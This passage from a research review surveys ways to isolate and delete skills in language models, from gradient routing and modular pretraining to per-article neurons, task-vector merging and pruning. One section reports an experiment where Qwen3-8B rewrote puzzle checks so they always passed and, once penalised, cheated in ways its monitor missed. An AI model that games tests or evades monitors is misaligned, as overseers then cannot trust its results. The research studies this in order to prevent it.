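The negative figures arise because the filtered models used the saved computation to train on more general text. Leaving out the biology articles looks like a good tradeoff here, since it removed nearly as much biology knowledge and did far less damage to related subjects. Shilov and colleagues argue that filtering will be less adequate for frontier models, which might learn something dangerous from the few examples that a filter misses. They also found that, among checkpoints with equal performance on other subjects, the masked model had the least knowledge of biology.

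The masked model relearned the removed biology knowledge slowly. The researchers fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it matched an ordinary model on biology. This took 50 steps after unlearning by representation misdirection, 325 for the model trained without biology articles, and 350 for both the more strictly filtered model and the masked model. The masked model had slightly worse general knowledge, which might have slowed its relearning, so the researchers also tested filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same level of general knowledge. The masked model was still about as slow as the one trained without biology articles, which is good evidence that the knowledge was erased.

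However, the masked model had not learned much biology even before the deletion. An ordinary model would have needed 85% less computation to match it on the subject. The experiment is therefore closer to keeping a subject out than to removing one the model had mastered. In another version, Shilov and colleagues reserved more neurons and also let the biology articles update some of the shared weights. An ordinary model would then have needed 30% less computation to match the masked model on biology before the deletion, and 88% less after it. This version is more useful to someone who wants both a knowledgeable model and a restricted one, but it removes less.

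### Examples that nobody labelled

If every example were labelled, a developer who never wanted the skill could leave the relevant examples out. Routing may help when some labels are missing, through an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the reserved weights have learned biology, they also help the model predict unlabelled biology texts. This reduces the prediction error, so training pushes the other weights less towards learning the same skill. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single position in the model's hidden features, and that position also came to represent words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento".

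Shilov and colleagues measured how much of a skill ends up outside the reserved weights. They trained a model of 64 million weights on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the skill to remove, and left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model train on all of it. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on all the English and just 965,000 tokens of Spanish, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This share stayed at or below 2% even with 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models, though the largest was still tiny. Spanish is also an easy skill to separate, since it has its own vocabulary and the English stories teach little of it.

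### Removable modules for several subjects

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, give each subject its own module, a small extra feed-forward block in every layer. A developer can then switch subjects on or off for different users. They trained a model of 800 million weights with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text on one of these subjects always updated that subject's module, and updated the shared weights half the time.

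With complete labels, the model performed about as well as five separately filtered models, both on the subjects it kept and on those it lost, with a fifth as much training. Training a model on everything except the four subjects, then adding a LoRA adapter for each, was simpler and worked equally well. If a skill has complete labels, it may be enough to keep it in a detachable part from the start, as SkillPacks do.

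The modules did better in two situations. Switching on all four at once did no harm, while combining the LoRA add-ons made the model worse. When only half of the data had labels, the modular model's loss on the removed subjects matched an ordinary model's after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for both filtering and LoRA. Some of that 60% is general language ability, which helps with any text and no method is meant to remove.

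The approach worked in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights. In larger models, removal was more complete relative to an ordinary model of the same size, and harder to reverse by fine-tuning on about 500,000 tokens. In a separate test on children's stories, Roland and colleagues increased the number of removable topics from 4 to 20. Removal became slightly less complete, but a clear gap remained between the kept and removed topics.

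### Six million separate sources

A separate module for each source becomes impractical when any one of millions of documents might need to be removed. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, solve this by letting sources share neurons in different combinations. Each layer of their model has 500 neurons that are always active and a pool of 8,000 others. The title of a Wikipedia article determines a pseudo-random choice of 100 neurons from the pool, and the model uses only these and the 500 always-active neurons when it trains on that article.

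A fact that appears only once ends up mostly in its article's own 100 neurons, although nothing forces it there. The shared neurons receive updates from every article, and these interfere with the fact. The article's own neurons receive far fewer competing updates, so they learn the fact first and leave little for the shared neurons to learn from it. Facts that appear in many articles accumulate in the shared neurons.

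Ghosal and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion weights on about 6 million articles, treating each as a separate source. To remove an article, they ran the model with the neurons of the most similar other article in place of its own. The model lost most facts found only in the removed article but kept facts that also appeared elsewhere, much like a model retrained without the article. Two standard unlearning methods damaged both kinds of fact at similar rates. On four standard tests of general ability, the model averaged 56.0%, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model of the same size.

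In a second experiment, a model was trained on web pages and the seven Harry Potter books, with the books treated as one source. With the books' neurons switched off, the model relearned the text about as slowly as a model that had never seen the books. When negative preference optimisation was used instead, fine-tuning undid its effect within ten steps.

These removals changed no weights, though, so anyone with the model's weights and the method for choosing neurons could use an article's title to switch it back on. Ghosal and colleagues point out that a developer can instead set the article's neurons to zero permanently. But with 6 million articles each using 100 neurons from a pool of 8,000, every neuron is shared by about 75,000 articles. One deletion would remove only 1.25 of another article's 100 neurons on average, but about 55 deletions would remove half of the pool. The design can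 therefore switch off any of millions of sources, but it can probably erase far fewer permanently.

Removing a source is also different from removing a skill, because most skills come from many documents and the design is meant to preserve whatever several sources teach. To remove a skill this way, a developer would have to group all the documents that teach it into one source before training, as Ghosal and colleagues did with the Harry Potter books.

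### Isolating a skill that is added later

Developers who start from a pretrained model, as most do, can still isolate what they add to it. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) froze a pretrained model and added two sets of new neurons, one to keep and one to delete. They wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in reinforcement learning by cheating. They updated only the neurons to be deleted on examples where a monitor detected cheating, and both sets on all other examples.

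They tested this on Qwen3-8B with arithmetic puzzles, where the model had to return both a solution and the code that checked it. The monitor could detect only one kind of cheating, replacing the check with one that always passes. When they penalised the cheating that the monitor detected, the model learned to cheat in another way on about 26% of attempts. With routing, deleting the second set of neurons reduced all cheating to nearly zero, and the model still solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before this training. When they deleted the same neurons from a model trained without routing, it cheated on about 22% of attempts.

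Absorption could explain this result, but a simpler explanation is that the model already earned full marks with the detectable cheat, so discovering the others would not have raised its score. Ward and colleagues saw undetected cheating decline in some smaller experiments where this simpler explanation fails, but they describe their evidence for absorption as weak. Unlike Shilov and colleagues, they did not find that different kinds of example clearly updated different sets of neurons.

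Fine-tuning a separate copy of the model for each task isolates skills more strictly. Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, add up the copies' task vectors, so subtracting one gives exactly the model that the remaining tasks would have produced. The sum is certain to contain the changes being subtracted, whereas a jointly trained model such as the robot policy may not.

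Adding up hundreds of task vectors usually lowers accuracy. TALL-masks can restore much of it, but each mask depends on all the other models, so removing one task would mean rebuilding every mask. Kuo and colleagues instead assign each weight a random direction, up or down, before training. Fine-tuning can move a weight only in that direction, and a task's mask consists of the weights that moved, so it doesn't depend on any other task. They merged up to 2,500 models this way. They discard the individual task vectors to save storage and retrain one when someone asks for its removal, which requires the original examples and an identical computing environment. A company could avoid both requirements by keeping the vectors.

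### Pruning a model before unlearning

An older and weaker form of preparation is to reduce the number of weights involved in unlearning. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, first prune a model by setting its smallest weights to zero, then apply an ordinary unlearning method. They prove that, for gradient ascent, an upper bound on the distance between the unlearned model and a retrained one shrinks as more weights are pruned.

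They tested this by removing one class at a time from a CIFAR-10 model. The simplest unlearning method fine-tunes the model on the remaining classes and relies on the model to forget the removed class. After this fine-tuning, the full model still classified 77% of the removed class's training pictures correctly, compared with 26% for a model that had 95% of its weights pruned first. Pruning helped gradient ascent much less, but that method had already worked fairly well on the full model. Pruning doesn't put the class in known weights, and the fine-tuning still needs the remaining data.

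The choice of weights to prune may also depend on data that someone later wants to delete. In *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a network and pruned 60% of its weights, then repeated both steps without 5% of the data. Only about 58% of the pruned positions matched. They conclude that the deleted data had influenced the pruning. But two random selections of 60% would share about 60% of their positions, so such a low match suggests that the positions vary a lot between training runs even when no data is deleted. Training and pruning the network twice on the same data would show how much of the difference comes from the deletion.

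Their remedy, un-pruning, restores the pruned weights with new starting values, runs an unlearning method on the whole network, and prunes it again. With 60% of the weights pruned, five of the six unlearning methods they tried left the result almost as far from a retrained and repruned network as the original was.

*Ready2Unlearn* (2025) prepares a model for unlearning without pruning it. It steers training towards weights from which gradient ascent can later remove examples quickly, but the removal step still requires those examples.

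### What the developer must know in advance

Isolating a skill requires data during training instead of at removal. Whoever trains the model needs labels for the examples of the skill, or at least for a good share of them, and has to decide in advance what might need removing. That is feasible for virology, which developers already worry about. It is much harder for a fault that nobody has noticed, and Ghosal and colleagues leave open what to do when a removal request doesn't match the sources chosen in advance. Later training could also undo the separation, and neither they nor Roland and colleagues tested whether it lasts through the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

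This kind of training doesn't help remove skills a model already has. Ward and colleagues could isolate what Qwen3-8B learned in their own training, but deleting the new neurons can't remove anything stored in the original, frozen weights. As with the ℓ1 penalty and training for disentanglement, someone who downloads a model benefits only if its developer trained it with the method, and here the developer must also say which weights to delete.

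### When wanted skills depend on the deleted weights

Removing a model's knowledge of biology is bound to weaken its knowledge of medicine to some extent, because medicine depends on biology. Shilov and colleagues' filtered model trained on all the medicine, chemistry and environment articles, but was still 7% worse on those subjects by their compute-based measure. Any method that really removes biology should do similar harm.

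The penalty for selective gradient masking was 38%, and absorption may explain much of the difference. The reserved weights helped to predict unlabelled biology. They could also have helped to predict unlabelled medicine, and some medical knowledge would then have ended up in weights that the researchers later deleted. Absorption makes routing tolerant of missing labels, but in that case it would also make routing less precise. Only a random 10% of the other articles had the label that made the model train without its biology weights. Labelling more of the medical articles this way might protect medical knowledge better, but any biology in them would then go into the weights that stay.

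Ward and colleagues describe a similar risk. In their experiments, honest solutions updated both sets of neurons, so the set they deleted may have held part of the useful skill. They reduced this risk by also training the model with only the neurons it would keep. Without this extra training, performance on the intended task fell to nearly zero in two of six small test environments and below the original model's level in another.
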